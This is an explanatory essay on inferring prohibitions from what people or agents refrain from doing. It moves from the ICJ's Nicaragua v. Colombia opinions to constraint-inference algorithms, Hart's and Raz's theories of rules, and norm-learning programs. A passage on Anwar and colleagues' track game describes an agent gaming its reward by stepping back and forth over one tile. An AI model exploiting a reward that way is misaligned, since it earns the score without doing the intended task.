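One way to separate duty from fear of an objection is to look at what states do when no submission is at risk. A government arguing before an international court, for example, has no need to please its neighbour. Tomka lists several that accepted or asserted overlapping rights in such cases, including Bangladesh, Canada, Ghana, the Maldives and the United States. He also lists ten states, including France and Russia, whose filings with the shelf commission reached into a neighbour's zone. In total, he finds up to 20 states whose conduct contradicts the rule, a large number compared with 39.

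Governments argue for whatever legal position suits their case, so their pleadings are not neutral evidence. Some of the overlaps were small wedges of seabed left over when a court adjusted a boundary, and the Court dismissed these as incidental. Tomka persuasively replies that if the law rules out any overlap between the two kinds of rights, it rules out small overlaps too.

Treaties support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Separate opinion of Judge Xue*, by a judge who voted with the majority, describes a 1997 agreement that places Australian seabed under Indonesian waters. The agreement has not entered into force, but the two governments evidently did not think the law forbade the arrangement. Xue also discusses a 2006 treaty in which Micronesia and Palau each promised not to claim a shelf that intruded into the other's zone. Colombia cited this promise as support for the rule,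 but Xue argues that the two states would not have needed it if custom already forbade such claims. Since states also use treaties to confirm existing law, the promise is weak evidence for either side.

The Court's best evidence of this kind is that it knew of no such claim by a coastal state outside the treaty. Those states had no submissions to protect, so fear of a blocked submission cannot explain their restraint. But there are few of them, and the Court did not say how many had seabed that would have supported a claim. One of them, the United States, had told the *Gulf of Maine* chamber that states did not treat such overlaps as a problem to be avoided.

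A few submissions give reasons for holding back. Iwasawa quotes two, one by Ecuador and one by Ecuador and Costa Rica together, that refer to "great caution" to avoid prejudicing the limits of Peru and Colombia. A third, by Indonesia, lists Australia's 200-mile shelf around Christmas Island among the "constraints" on its claim. Indonesia's wording suggests respect for a legal limit, but the other two submissions could equally reflect a wish to avoid a quarrel. All three date from December 2020 or later, at least seven years into the case between Nicaragua and Colombia, so they are little evidence of why earlier states held back.

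Iwasawa also relies on the protests of affected neighbours. A state would probably protest against a claim to its seabed whether or not it believed in a general prohibition, so a protest's wording matters more than its existence. Nicaragua told the Court that no protest had invoked a customary rule giving the 200-mile zone automatic priority.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Skotnikov* (2023) adds that the submissions come from parties to a treaty, acting within that treaty's procedure, so they may not be evidence of custom. Charlesworth, who also dissented, answers that some states stopped at the 200-mile lines of Peru and Colombia, which had not joined the treaty and could claim no rights under it. She is prepared to accept that the abstaining states had a legal conviction, but she thinks it was most likely about how courts should divide overlapping areas. Such a rule, unlike the Court's,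 would allow exceptions.

Kong and Chen (2025) side with the dissenters in *A critical Analysis of the ICJ's Identification of Customary International Law*. They conclude that the practice was not widespread, representative or consistent enough, and that the Court merely inferred *opinio juris* from it. They call the result a legislative exercise. Their criticism of the practice is harder to sustain than their criticism of the inference, since even Robinson accepted that the practice was sufficiently widespread and uniform.

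Kirgis's theory does not clearly support the Court either. Abstention in 51 of 55 submissions would put the practice near the consistent end of his scale, where a court needs little other evidence of belief. But his proviso excludes practice that states are shown to have followed for non-legal reasons. Trinidad and Tobago has been shown to have abstained for such a reason, and the other states had the same reason under the procedure.

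The argument from cost would be much stronger if the abstaining agents had little in common and could have taken what they gave up without penalty. On the estate, this would be the case if a resident late for a train, a child chasing a ball and a courier in a hurry all went round the lawn, even at night when nobody was watching. The residents would be more like the states in *Nicaragua v. Colombia* if the landlord froze the parking permit of anyone whose neighbour complained, because they would then have good reason to keep off the grass whether or not they thought crossing it was forbidden.

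## How algorithms infer prohibitions from what demonstrators never do

Colombia argued that states would not give up valuable seabed unless they thought the law required it. Engineers who work on constraint inference reason the same way. If someone could have reached a goal by a better route but took a worse one, they infer that something must have ruled out the better route. The judges in *Nicaragua v. Colombia* disagreed about whether the abstaining states had given anything up. The designers of most constraint inference algorithms avoid that dispute by assuming they already know what each route is worth to the demonstrator.

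### Cheaper paths that nobody took

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned the argument into an algorithm for robots. The learner starts with a few safe demonstrations, the known limits on movement and a formula for the quantity to be minimized, such as path length. It then generates other paths within those limits that reach the same goal with a lower value of that quantity. If the demonstrators always chose the permitted path with the lowest value, each of these other paths must break some unknown constraint.

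The algorithm divides the space into cells and searches for a map that gives each cell *z* a mark O(*z*), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The map has to meet two conditions:

- along every demonstrated path, the marks add up to 0;
- along every cheaper path, the marks add up to at least 1.

Every cell that a demonstrator entered is safe, and every more efficient path crosses at least one unsafe cell. Because the second condition does not identify which cell is unsafe, Chou and colleagues also generate paths that depart from a demonstration at only a few points, which leaves fewer candidates for the unsafe cell.

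One test used a five-by-five grid in which the demonstrators took the shortest way round a U-shaped forbidden area. At the start there were 2²⁵ possible maps of the forbidden cells, or about 33.5 million. The table gives the number that remained after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Maps left, using only the paths taken | Maps left, using the cheaper paths not taken as well |
|---|---|---|
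| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the paths the demonstrator passed up had narrowed the candidate maps from 256 to 3. The last three differ over two cells, and more demonstrations would not have separated them because no task on this grid has a more efficient path that enters only one of those cells.

More generally, Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can be certain only about the outer shell of a forbidden area, which is no thicker than the distance the robot covers in one time step. Any path into the middle has to cross the edge, so a ban on the edge is enough to explain why nobody took one. Residents who walk round a lawn may show that stepping onto its edge is forbidden, but their detours are not separate evidence that the middle is forbidden too.

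The method assumes a known cost to avoid an ambiguity. If the learner had to work out the demonstrator's costs too, it could not tell whether a detour avoided a penalty or was just the path the demonstrator liked best.

The paper also relaxes the assumption that demonstrators are perfect. In a driving simulator, people steered a car around a box and between some trees. If a person's path cost *c*, the learner treated any path costing less than 0.9*c* as certainly unsafe. Between 0.9*c* and *c*, the probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0, so avoiding a path that was only slightly better was weak evidence that it was unsafe. This is a sensible way to treat residents who ignore a short cut that would save them half a minute. The learned map was less accurate than in any of the paper's other experiments, as expected when the learner may mislabel some paths.

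### The ban that explains the most

Many different maps can satisfy the two conditions, and the method has no principled way to rank them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) ranks possible bans by how probable each would make the demonstrations. It starts with a known reward R for every path and a model of the situation that lacks the unknown constraints.

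They assume that demonstrators usually choose well but not always. The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(path) = e^R(path) / Z

Here Z is the sum of e^R over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

A ban C removes every path that contains the banned act. The sum over the remaining paths, Z(C), is smaller than Z, so each remaining path becomes more probable. If no demonstration breaks the ban, the probability of *N* independent demonstrations is

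P(demonstrations | C) = (product of e^R over the demonstrations) / Z(C)ᴺ

If even one demonstration breaks the ban, the probability is zero. Since the rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, the learner can raise this probability only by making Z(C) smaller. The best ban is therefore

C* = the ban that removes the most probability, among those that exclude no demonstration

If an unconstrained demonstrator would have taken one of the removed paths with probability *p*, the ban makes the record 1/(1 − *p*)ᴺ times as probable. This is the formula from the lawn example, 1/*q*ᴺ, with *q* = 1 − *p*. Here *q* follows from the rewards, whereas its values in the lawn example were invented.

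### Three routes and five walkers

Suppose three routes lead from the car park to a building, worth 3, 1 and 0 to the residents. The learner has recorded five walks, all on the second route. The exponentials of the rewards are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and their sum, Z, is about 23.80. Without a ban, 84 percent of walkers would take the first route, 11 percent the second and 4 percent the third.

| Ban | Z(C) | Probability of the second route | Probability of the five walks, relative to no ban |
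|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.80 | 11.4% | 1 |
| First route | 3.72 | 73.1% | about 10,750 |
| Third route | 22.80 | 11.9% | about 1.24 |
| Both | 2.72 | 100% | about 51,500 |

The five walks are strong evidence of a ban on the first route, since most people would otherwise have used it. They are almost no evidence of a ban on the third route alone, because five people would probably not have taken that route anyway.

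The result for the first route depends on its value. Suppose the engineer has overlooked some mud, and the route is really worth 0 to the residents. Z is then 4.72, and a ban on the first route makes the walks only about 3.3 times as probable. An engineer who still assumes a value of 3 will calculate a factor of 10,750 from the same five walks. The dissenting judges raised the same kind of doubt about the seabed when they asked whether a claim would have been worth its cost. If the engineer does not know the reward at all, a dislike of the first route may explain the walks as well as a ban does.

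The last row of the table shows another problem. Banning both routes fits best, and would do so whatever the numbers were, because banning something nobody did always leaves more probability for what people did do. Scobee and Sastry point out that a learner free to ban any combination of acts will always ban everything it has not observed.

### When to stop adding bans

Scobee and Sastry's solution is to consider only simple bans, each on one place, one type of action or one feature of the environment, and to add them one at a time. At every step the algorithm adds the ban that removes the most remaining probability. This shortcut can miss the best combination, but they prove that after two steps the chosen bans remove at least 75 percent of the probability that the best pair would remove. For any number of steps, the figure is at least about 63 percent.

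After each step, the algorithm uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the paths it now predicts with the paths in the record. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The algorithm stops when the next ban would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. In the three-route example, the divergence is 2.17 with no ban, 0.31 after a ban on the first route and 0 after a ban on both. At the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, the algorithm would ban both routes. At a threshold of 0.5, it would leave the third route open.

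With only five walks, the second ban is premature. If the first route is closed and the third is open, 27 percent of walkers should take the third, so the chance that five in a row avoid it is about one in five. Five hundred such walks would make a ban on the third route very credible, but the divergence is the same for five identical walks as for five hundred. Scobee and Sastry chose it because they did not want the stopping point to depend on the number of demonstrations. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to allow for a small sample.

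Their simulations show this effect on a nine-by-nine grid, where walkers who preferred short paths went from one bottom corner to a goal in the other. More of the inferred bans were false when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the record closely even though many of the bans were false.

With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, every ban the algorithm found was real, but it missed at least one, the ban on diagonal moves up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly any walker would have made such a move even if it were allowed, and its absence was little evidence of a ban. This type of learner cannot detect a rule against something that nobody wants to do.

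Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room to a fixed goal, with an obstacle on the floor in between. The learner divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It marked enough of the squares the obstacle covered to make any path through it unlikely, but not all of them. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle, but probably also added more false marks.

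This experiment's strength is that Scobee and Sastry estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, rather than guessing what people wanted. The delivery company could do something similar if it had film of the estate from before the residents began to avoid the lawn.

### Speed limits and engines

The volunteers were walking round a physical object, so the experiment did not involve a prohibition. This fits the paper's definition of a constraint, which covers behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited". Scobee and Sastry illustrate it with a general model of a car that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². A particular road may have a speed limit of 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine may be too weak to accelerate at more than 4 m/s². The method treats both limits as constraints.

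The method has to treat the law and the engine alike, because both remove paths from the sum Z. The factor of 10,750 in the three-route example therefore compares the hypothesis that something closed the first route with the hypothesis that nothing did. Like the film of the lawn, the method cannot provide evidence for a sign over a fence. It can provide good evidence that an abstention needs an explanation, but not that the explanation is a rule.

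*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) adds a third possible cause of abstention, which is danger. In its introductory example, agents earn more the faster they reach a goal. The quickest route crosses a lower bridge, but a lion is waiting there, so the expert takes a longer route over an upper bridge. A learner that observes this detour can conclude that it should avoid the lower bridge for some unknown reason. The expert avoids that bridge out of prudence, though no rule forbids crossing it.

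As on the estate, the reason for avoiding something matters once the robot differs from the demonstrator or conditions change. A car with a stronger engine can safely ignore the old limit on acceleration but must still keep to the speed limit. When the lion leaves, the lower bridge becomes the better route. Engineers could separate some of these causes by observing different kinds of demonstrator. If cars with weak and powerful engines all stay below 100 km/h, the engine is probably not the reason, but danger still could be.

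### From grids to robots and roads

Scobee and Sastry's method works through a list of separate places and actions, which is impractical for a robot with many joints that can move by any amount. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network that estimates how permissible each action is in each state. Their program repeatedly trains an agent to maximize its reward under the current constraints, then adjusts the network to rate whatever the agent does and the experts don't as less permissible. A penalty on the number of bans makes the network less likely to forbid everything the experts don't do.

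In one of their tests, a game, the agent is supposed to drive clockwise round a track and earns points for each golden tile. An agent trained only to earn points steps back and forth over a single tile and collects more than the experts do. The experts passed up these points, and from their demonstrations the program learned a constraint that prevented the trick. In two further tests, simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Ant could run backwards more easily than forwards, but a hidden constraint forbade them to go more than three units back. In all three tests, agents trained with the learned constraints did about as well as the experts.

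The constraint learned from the Ant was then transferred to two other robots, a simple moving point and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from the paper's own method let the new robots perform at expert level. Two simpler methods produced constraints that the new robots never violated, but those robots earned less reward than robots with no constraint, apparently because the methods had forbidden too much. A low number of violations is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right rule, since a learner that forbids nearly everything will also have few violations. The transfer could work because the hidden constraint concerned a place. If the Ant had avoided an area because its legs could not cope with the ground, the same procedure would have passed a pointless ban to a robot that could cross it.

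Prohibitions are also harder to infer when actions have uncertain outcomes. A careful walker on slippery ground avoids both a forbidden area and its edge, so the avoided area is larger than the forbidden one. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) adapts the method to such conditions. It defines a constraint as a maximum permitted risk of ending up in a place, and sets that maximum just high enough to allow every risk that a demonstrator took.

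The algorithm was tested on 100 simulated demonstrations in which each move had a 10 percent chance of going in a random wrong direction. The first five constraints it selected were real. The sixth was a mistake at the edge of the area the demonstrators had used, and the algorithm failed to find constraints outside that area. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same 10 percent failure rate and allows for soft constraints, which an agent may sometimes break.

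*How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) applied the idea to recordings of traffic on US 101, an American highway. Its program plans the best path for a car under the current constraints, choosing among 91 candidates. It then marks as forbidden anything in the plan that human drivers hardly ever do, and repeats the process. With the learned constraints, the planner collided with other vehicles or left the road in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The other cars in the test replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the planner.

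This result is useful for road safety, but it is not evidence that the program learned traffic law. Drivers keep their distance from a lorry out of fear, habit and respect for the law, and the program gives all three the same label.

### How sure the learner can be

A program that outputs a single set of bans doesn't show how doubtful some of them are. Suppose an observer of the three routes starts by giving equal probability to no ban, a ban on the first route, a ban on the third and a ban on both. After the five walks, he should be almost certain that the first route is closed, but only 83 percent sure about the third. If he had started with a 10 percent chance of a ban on each route, he would still be almost certain about the first, but only 35 percent sure about the third. The observer's initial assumptions matter more when the walker gives up only a small gain by avoiding a route.

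Researchers have developed several ways to report such doubt. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) counts a state as guaranteed unsafe only if every constraint that fits the demonstrations marks it unsafe. Bayesian methods instead estimate a probability for each possible constraint. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a Bayesian method for complex tasks and a set of standard tests for the field.

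Like most such methods, theirs assumes a known reward. They test it on five simulated robots and two highway tasks, one with a speed limit of 40 m/s and the other with a minimum distance of 20 metres between cars. The table compares their method with one that estimates a single best constraint, following Scobee and Sastry. It gives the percentage of 100 runs in which an agent trained with the learned constraint broke the true one.

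| Task | Single best constraint | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 41% | 31% |

The Bayesian method did better on six of the seven tasks, though on some of them its agents still broke the constraint in more than a third of runs. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution, since the agent has to satisfy every constraint the program draws from the distribution. The extra caution did not generally reduce reward, and on most of the robot tasks the agents earned more before any violation than those trained on a single constraint.

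The benchmark's designers tuned every constraint so that an agent unaware of it would tend to break it to get more reward. In this setting, they can reasonably infer that places no expert visited "must be unsafe". Outside the benchmark, people leave many places unvisited because they would gain nothing by going there.

Even the highway tasks use artificial experts, which the researchers trained to obey the chosen limits in scenes reconstructed from real traffic. Liu and colleagues did this because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow, so they would have had no correct answer to check the learner's against. The scores therefore measure how well a method recovers a limit set by an engineer, not how well it explains human abstention. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same evaluation procedure, again on five robot tasks and two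 highway tasks.

### Imperfect demonstrators and scarce demonstrations

In Scobee and Sastry's formula, a single violation rules out a ban. By that standard, the four submissions that did claim seabed inside a neighbour's zone would have refuted Colombia's rule. Lawyers do not reason this way, because a rule can still hold after someone breaks it, particularly when others protest. Scobee and Sastry recognised the problem and hoped that later work would cover constraints that people usually, but not always, follow.

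Liu and colleagues measured how much violations matter by adding random actions to the experts' behaviour, so that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations broke the constraint. As this share rose, agents trained on the demonstrations broke the constraint more often and earned less reward. The method that estimates a single constraint performed best, but it too became much worse at 80 percent.

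A person can help by saying which demonstrations are bad. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a method in which a user sorts demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and indicates how far apart the groups are. The program then estimates which features carry a penalty and how large it is. In one test, the penalty was 10 points for entering one area and 100 for entering another, and the program had to recover both figures. The paper reports that the method estimates constraints of different severity more accurately than earlier ones. The method must still be given the ordinary reward, and it no longer learns from abstention alone, because the user has also shown it violations and judged them.

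A good demonstration can give evidence of a limit when the demonstrator goes right up to it and stops, even though going further would increase the reward. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, look for straight-line limits under which the recorded path is the best available. They add limits one by one and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a set amount, much as Scobee and Sastry do.

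Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) extend the approach in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, training agents to follow several demonstrated constraints of different types at once. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version that can combine demonstrations of different tasks that share a constraint, again with known rewards.

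*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a program that chooses start and goal points where a demonstration should most reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. The delivery company could do the same by asking residents to walk between two points on opposite sides of the lawn. If they go round even when the detour is long, their abstention is much better evidence of a rule than a month of film in which hardly anyone had a reason to cross.

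Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) give the most recent version of the argument from forgone gain in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They prove that if an expert takes the best permitted path, any path that earns more reward must break the constraint at some point. Otherwise the expert could have taken it, and the expert's own path would not have been the best one permitted. The comparison has to include what the agent can still earn afterwards, because a path may bring a quick gain and then lead to a dead end.

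One method first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions, predicts the results, and trains a neural network to treat alternatives that would earn more reward than the expert's actions as violations. No robot has to break the constraint during training, which is an advantage over the main earlier method for learning from fixed recordings, because that method also needs examples of behaviour that may be unsafe.

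Zhang and colleagues tested their method and an earlier one in four mazes, comparing the forbidden area that each inferred with the true one. The score was the overlap between the two areas divided by the total area covered by either. The new method averaged 0.707 and the earlier one 0.425. On five robot tasks, agents trained with the new method broke the hidden constraint 34.6 to 96.8 percent less often.

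When Zhang and colleagues told the program what form the constraint took, it often needed only one demonstration. It estimated the limit for HalfCheetah at −2.98, when the true value was −3, and found the exact value for a simulated quadcopter. For the Ant, it estimated −2.05 instead of −3, wrongly ruling out almost a third of the permitted space behind the starting point. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fitted the conditions for an optimal path less well. If an expert doesn't make full use of what is allowed, the program can infer a broader prohibition than the real one.

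They do not expect their assumptions to hold exactly in practice, and they list the need for a known reward as one of the method's limitations. The main method therefore still depends on the assumption Chou and colleagues made in 2018, that the engineer knows what the demonstrator was giving up.

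## The view that a rule shows in how people treat those who break it

Constraint inference uses the routes residents take and the short cuts they pass up, but not what happens when somebody steps on the grass. If a neighbour shouts at that person and he apologises, an observer learns something that watching an empty lawn for a month could not show. A fence or a lack of interest in the short cut can keep people off the grass, but neither gives anyone a reason to scold a person who crosses it. Some legal philosophers and computer scientists therefore look for a rule mainly in how people react when someone breaks it.

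### Habits and rules

The classic statement of this view is in *The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A group has a habit, such as going to the cinema on Saturday nights, if most of its members do the same thing. A social rule requires more, and Hart names three differences:

- When someone departs from a rule, others criticise him and press him to conform. Nobody need object when someone breaks with a habit.
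- People generally accept that the departure is a good reason for the criticism.
- At least some members regard the conduct as a standard for the whole group, themselves included. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view.

The attitude resembles *opinio juris*, but it can accompany rules of any kind, including those of games and good manners.

Hart describes an observer who watches a traffic signal for some time and reports only that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. The observer treats the red light as a sign of what drivers will do, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. The delivery company is in much the same position as the observer when it watches its film of the lawn.

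Hart's observer may also learn to predict that drivers who don't stop will meet with hostility and punishment, yet still miss drivers' reason for stopping. On Hart's account, reactions are evidence of a rule but do not amount to one. If a gang beats up anyone who walks down its street, people will keep away, but they won't think the beatings are justified.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) drops the requirement of justification. It defines conduct as normative when a generally applicable convention encourages it or discourages the alternative. An observer can apply this definition without knowing anyone's attitudes. But staying out of the gang's street could then count as a norm if the gang regularly beat people who entered, strangers as well as personal enemies.

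### When everyone has the same good reason

G. J. Warnock in *The Object of Morality* (1971) and Joseph Raz in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) objected that people may all act on the same good reason without having a rule. Suppose villagers never swim in a river where crocodiles live. They scold anyone who tries, and the swimmer admits that they are right. All of Hart's signs are present, yet the villagers need not believe in a rule against swimming, because each of them sees the danger. Criticism may therefore show only that people think an act foolish, and prudence could still explain why they abstain from it.

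Hart conceded much of this in a postscript published in 1994, after his death. He limited his account to conventional rules, which people accept partly because the rest of the group conforms. That excludes the villagers' rule, since they would stay out of the river whatever their neighbours did.

Raz thought that a rule gives people what he called an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a friend offers Ann an investment that is open only until midnight. Ann is tired after a long day, and she has a rule against making such decisions when she is tired. She turns the offer down without judging it to be bad, because her rule bars her from acting on the offer's merits that night.

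This suggests a test. If the villagers learn that the crocodiles are gone, they should start to swim. But residents who follow a rule should keep off the lawn even on a dry day when they are late. The test has limits because most rules exclude only some reasons, so a resident who runs across the grass to help a neighbour who has collapsed may still accept the rule.

### Jennings's three questions

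Constitutional lawyers have to distinguish mere habits from conventions, which are unwritten rules that politicians follow but no court enforces. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings proposed asking what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. He thought that one precedent with a good reason might be enough to establish a convention, but that a long string of precedents without a reason would prove nothing unless the people involved had certainly regarded themselves as bound.

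The Supreme Court of Canada used these questions in the Patriation Reference of 1981. Pierre Trudeau's federal government wanted to ask the British Parliament to amend Canada's constitution, although eight of the ten provinces objected. The judges held, seven to two, that no law required the provinces' consent, but also held, six to three, that a convention required a substantial degree of it.

Some of the precedents were abstentions. In 1951, for example, the federal government dropped an amendment on indirect taxation after Ontario and Quebec refused to agree. The government had proposed the amendment itself, so indifference cannot explain the decision, though a wish to avoid a quarrel could. The majority accepted that the precedents were not enough on their own. As evidence of belief, they relied on statements by politicians and a 1965 government White Paper, which set out the principle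 that the federal government would not seek such changes without provincial agreement. The reason for the rule was federalism, since without the rule the federal government could reduce the provinces' powers by itself.

The same questions help with the two-term tradition in the United States. Until 1940 no president served more than two terms, although the constitution allowed it. Only eight presidents before Franklin Roosevelt completed two terms, so the precedents are fewer than they seem. Some of them also had other reasons to leave. George Washington longed to retire, and Woodrow Wilson was seriously ill.

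There is better evidence that people believed in the two-term rule. Thomas Jefferson said in 1807 that if neither the constitution nor practice limited a president's service, the office would in effect become one for life, which is also a good reason for the rule. In 1875, when there was talk of a third term for Ulysses Grant, the House of Representatives resolved that breaking with the custom would be unwise and unpatriotic, with only 18 members voting against. Many of Grant's fellow Republicans supported the resolution, which is stronger evidence than his opponents' support, since a president's opponents will criticise almost anything he does. Grant sought the nomination anyway in 1880 and lost.

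Roosevelt then broke the tradition in 1940 and won. His opponents campaigned against a third term, but most voters either saw no binding rule or thought that the war in Europe justified an exception. The vote of 1875 supports the second reading, at least for politicians. The constitutional amendment of 1951, which limits presidents to two elections, is weak evidence for either reading, because people may write down a rule they already had after somebody breaks it, or create one because they never had it.

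### What people expect of one another

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and later work, sorts patterns of behaviour by what they depend on. People follow a custom because it suits them, whatever others do. They follow a descriptive norm because others follow it. They follow a social norm provided that others follow it and think people ought to. An investigator can therefore check whether people's conduct changes when their beliefs about others change. The table applies this test to residents who would quite like to use the short cut.

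| Why they keep off the lawn | If they learn that most neighbours now cross | If they learn that nobody minds, though few cross |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | They still keep off | They still keep off |
| Descriptive norm | They start to cross | They still keep off |
| Social norm | They start to cross | They start to cross |

A resident with a firm personal principle would keep off in both situations, so he would look like someone who follows a custom. The test can reveal a rule that a group sustains, but not one that a person follows alone.

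Mattei-Gentili (2026), in *Proving Customary Norms*, applies Bicchieri's account to international law. In his view, states have a customary norm when they follow a practice and each believes that the others think it ought to be followed. A government may dislike the norm. It also need not believe that the practice is already law, which removes the paradox about the first states to abstain.

Mattei-Gentili argues that courts should look for these expectations in criticism, in justifications that appeal to what other states expect, and in concealment. The United States repeatedly intervened in other countries but usually tried to hide it, and it condemned intervention by others. He takes the secrecy as a sign that the United States recognised the rule against intervention. But governments also keep operations secret so that they succeed, so concealment is better evidence when its only use is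 to escape blame.

He proposes a standard of proof under which the norm must be more probable than not, and the evidence must include criticism, justification or enforcement as well as regular behaviour. By that standard, the 51 submissions in *Nicaragua v. Colombia* would not have been enough by themselves. The neighbours' protests could have supplied the missing evidence, but only if they expressed disapproval and not just self-interest.

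The account is worse at distinguishing law from courtesy. Governments also expect a red carpet for a visiting head of state and would criticise a host who left it out. Mattei-Gentili answers that a norm becomes law when the legal system recognises it, whatever states believe about its legal status. That departs from the International Law Commission's conclusion 9, which requires a sense of legal right or obligation.

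### Machines that watch for rebukes

Several programs infer rules from how agents react to what others do. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) simulates a park where software agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A learning agent sees what nearby agents do and can recognise a sanction, such as a shout or a shake of the head, but doesn't know what the sanction is for. It collects the actions that came shortly before each sanction, looks for those that recur, and asks another agent whether there is a rule against them.

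In one test, four of the 100 agents punished littering. Every agent that a learner saw punished had eaten before littering. So even when the learner considered only what had preceded every sanction, the rule could have been against eating, littering, or eating followed by littering, and the learner had to ask other agents. The whole society had identified the rule by step 7 when learners could ask any agent that knew it, but not until step 91 when they could ask only the punishers.

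This learner gets no information from agents that obey. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combines obedience, breaches and sanctions in one calculation. The program compares each possible rule with the hypothesis that there is no rule, and multiplies the odds after every observation, as in the lawn example. The calculation requires knowing which routes would take an agent to its goal.

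Suppose two equally good routes lead to a goal, and a rule may forbid one of them. Let *c* be the chance that an agent decides to obey, and assume that otherwise it picks a route at random. In the experiments, a breach drew a rebuke about 98 percent of the time, and an innocent step drew one 1 percent of the time. The formulas then multiply the odds on the rule by

- 1 + *c* if the agent avoids the suspect route;
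- (1 − *c*) × 0.98 / 0.01 if it takes that route and others rebuke it;
- (1 − *c*) × 0.02 / 0.99 if it takes that route and nobody reacts.

| Observation | If 99% decide to obey | If 70% decide to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the route | 1.99 | 1.7 |
| Takes it, with a rebuke | about 1 | about 29 |
| Takes it, with no rebuke | about 1/5,000 | about 1/170 |

One rebuke is stronger evidence of a rule than six abstentions when breaches are common. If nearly everyone obeys, a breach followed by a rebuke leaves the odds that the rule exists almost unchanged, because the rebuke is strong evidence for the rule but the breach is about equally strong evidence against it. The same breach and rebuke would multiply those odds by about ten if people rebuked innocent conduct only once in a thousand times.

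A breach that nobody minds is the most informative event in the table, as long as others would normally notice and object. The judges in *Lotus* reasoned this way when they gave weight to the lack of protest against the Italian and Belgian trials.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the program on a network of 35 places. When breaches were rare, 65 percent of the plans it chose after 20 observations complied with the true rules, and it allowed 96 percent of the plans that complied. For the earlier method based on sanctions, the figures were 45 and 5 percent respectively. The comparison somewhat favoured the new program because the rules were written in its format. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) later removed the need to list every possible rule in advance.

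*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that infers rules without relying on sanctions. It watches three experienced agents gather apples and clean a river, and assumes they all share the same rules. With five of 68 possible rules in force, it found 83 percent of the real rules within 300 steps, but only 32 percent of the rules it inferred were real.

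Some of the false rules merely overlapped with true ones. Others were what the paper calls "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For instance, the learner concluded that nobody may move when more than 55 percent of the river is dirty. The agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never became that dirty, so nobody had the chance to break such a rule. A rebuke could have helped separate the real prohibitions from the accidental ones.

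Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents, and the learners still converged on shared rules, many of them useless. Each learner tried out possible rules and took the others' behaviour as evidence of what was required. If members of a group too readily interpret abstention as obedience, they can therefore create a prohibition while believing that it already existed.

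*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a similar task. The model spends 200 steps as a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with an arbitrary hidden rule. It can see everyone's moves, and a red cross marks anyone who breaks the rule. Afterwards it has to complete errands without breaking the rule itself. Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7 percent, so its main difficulty was finding the rule.

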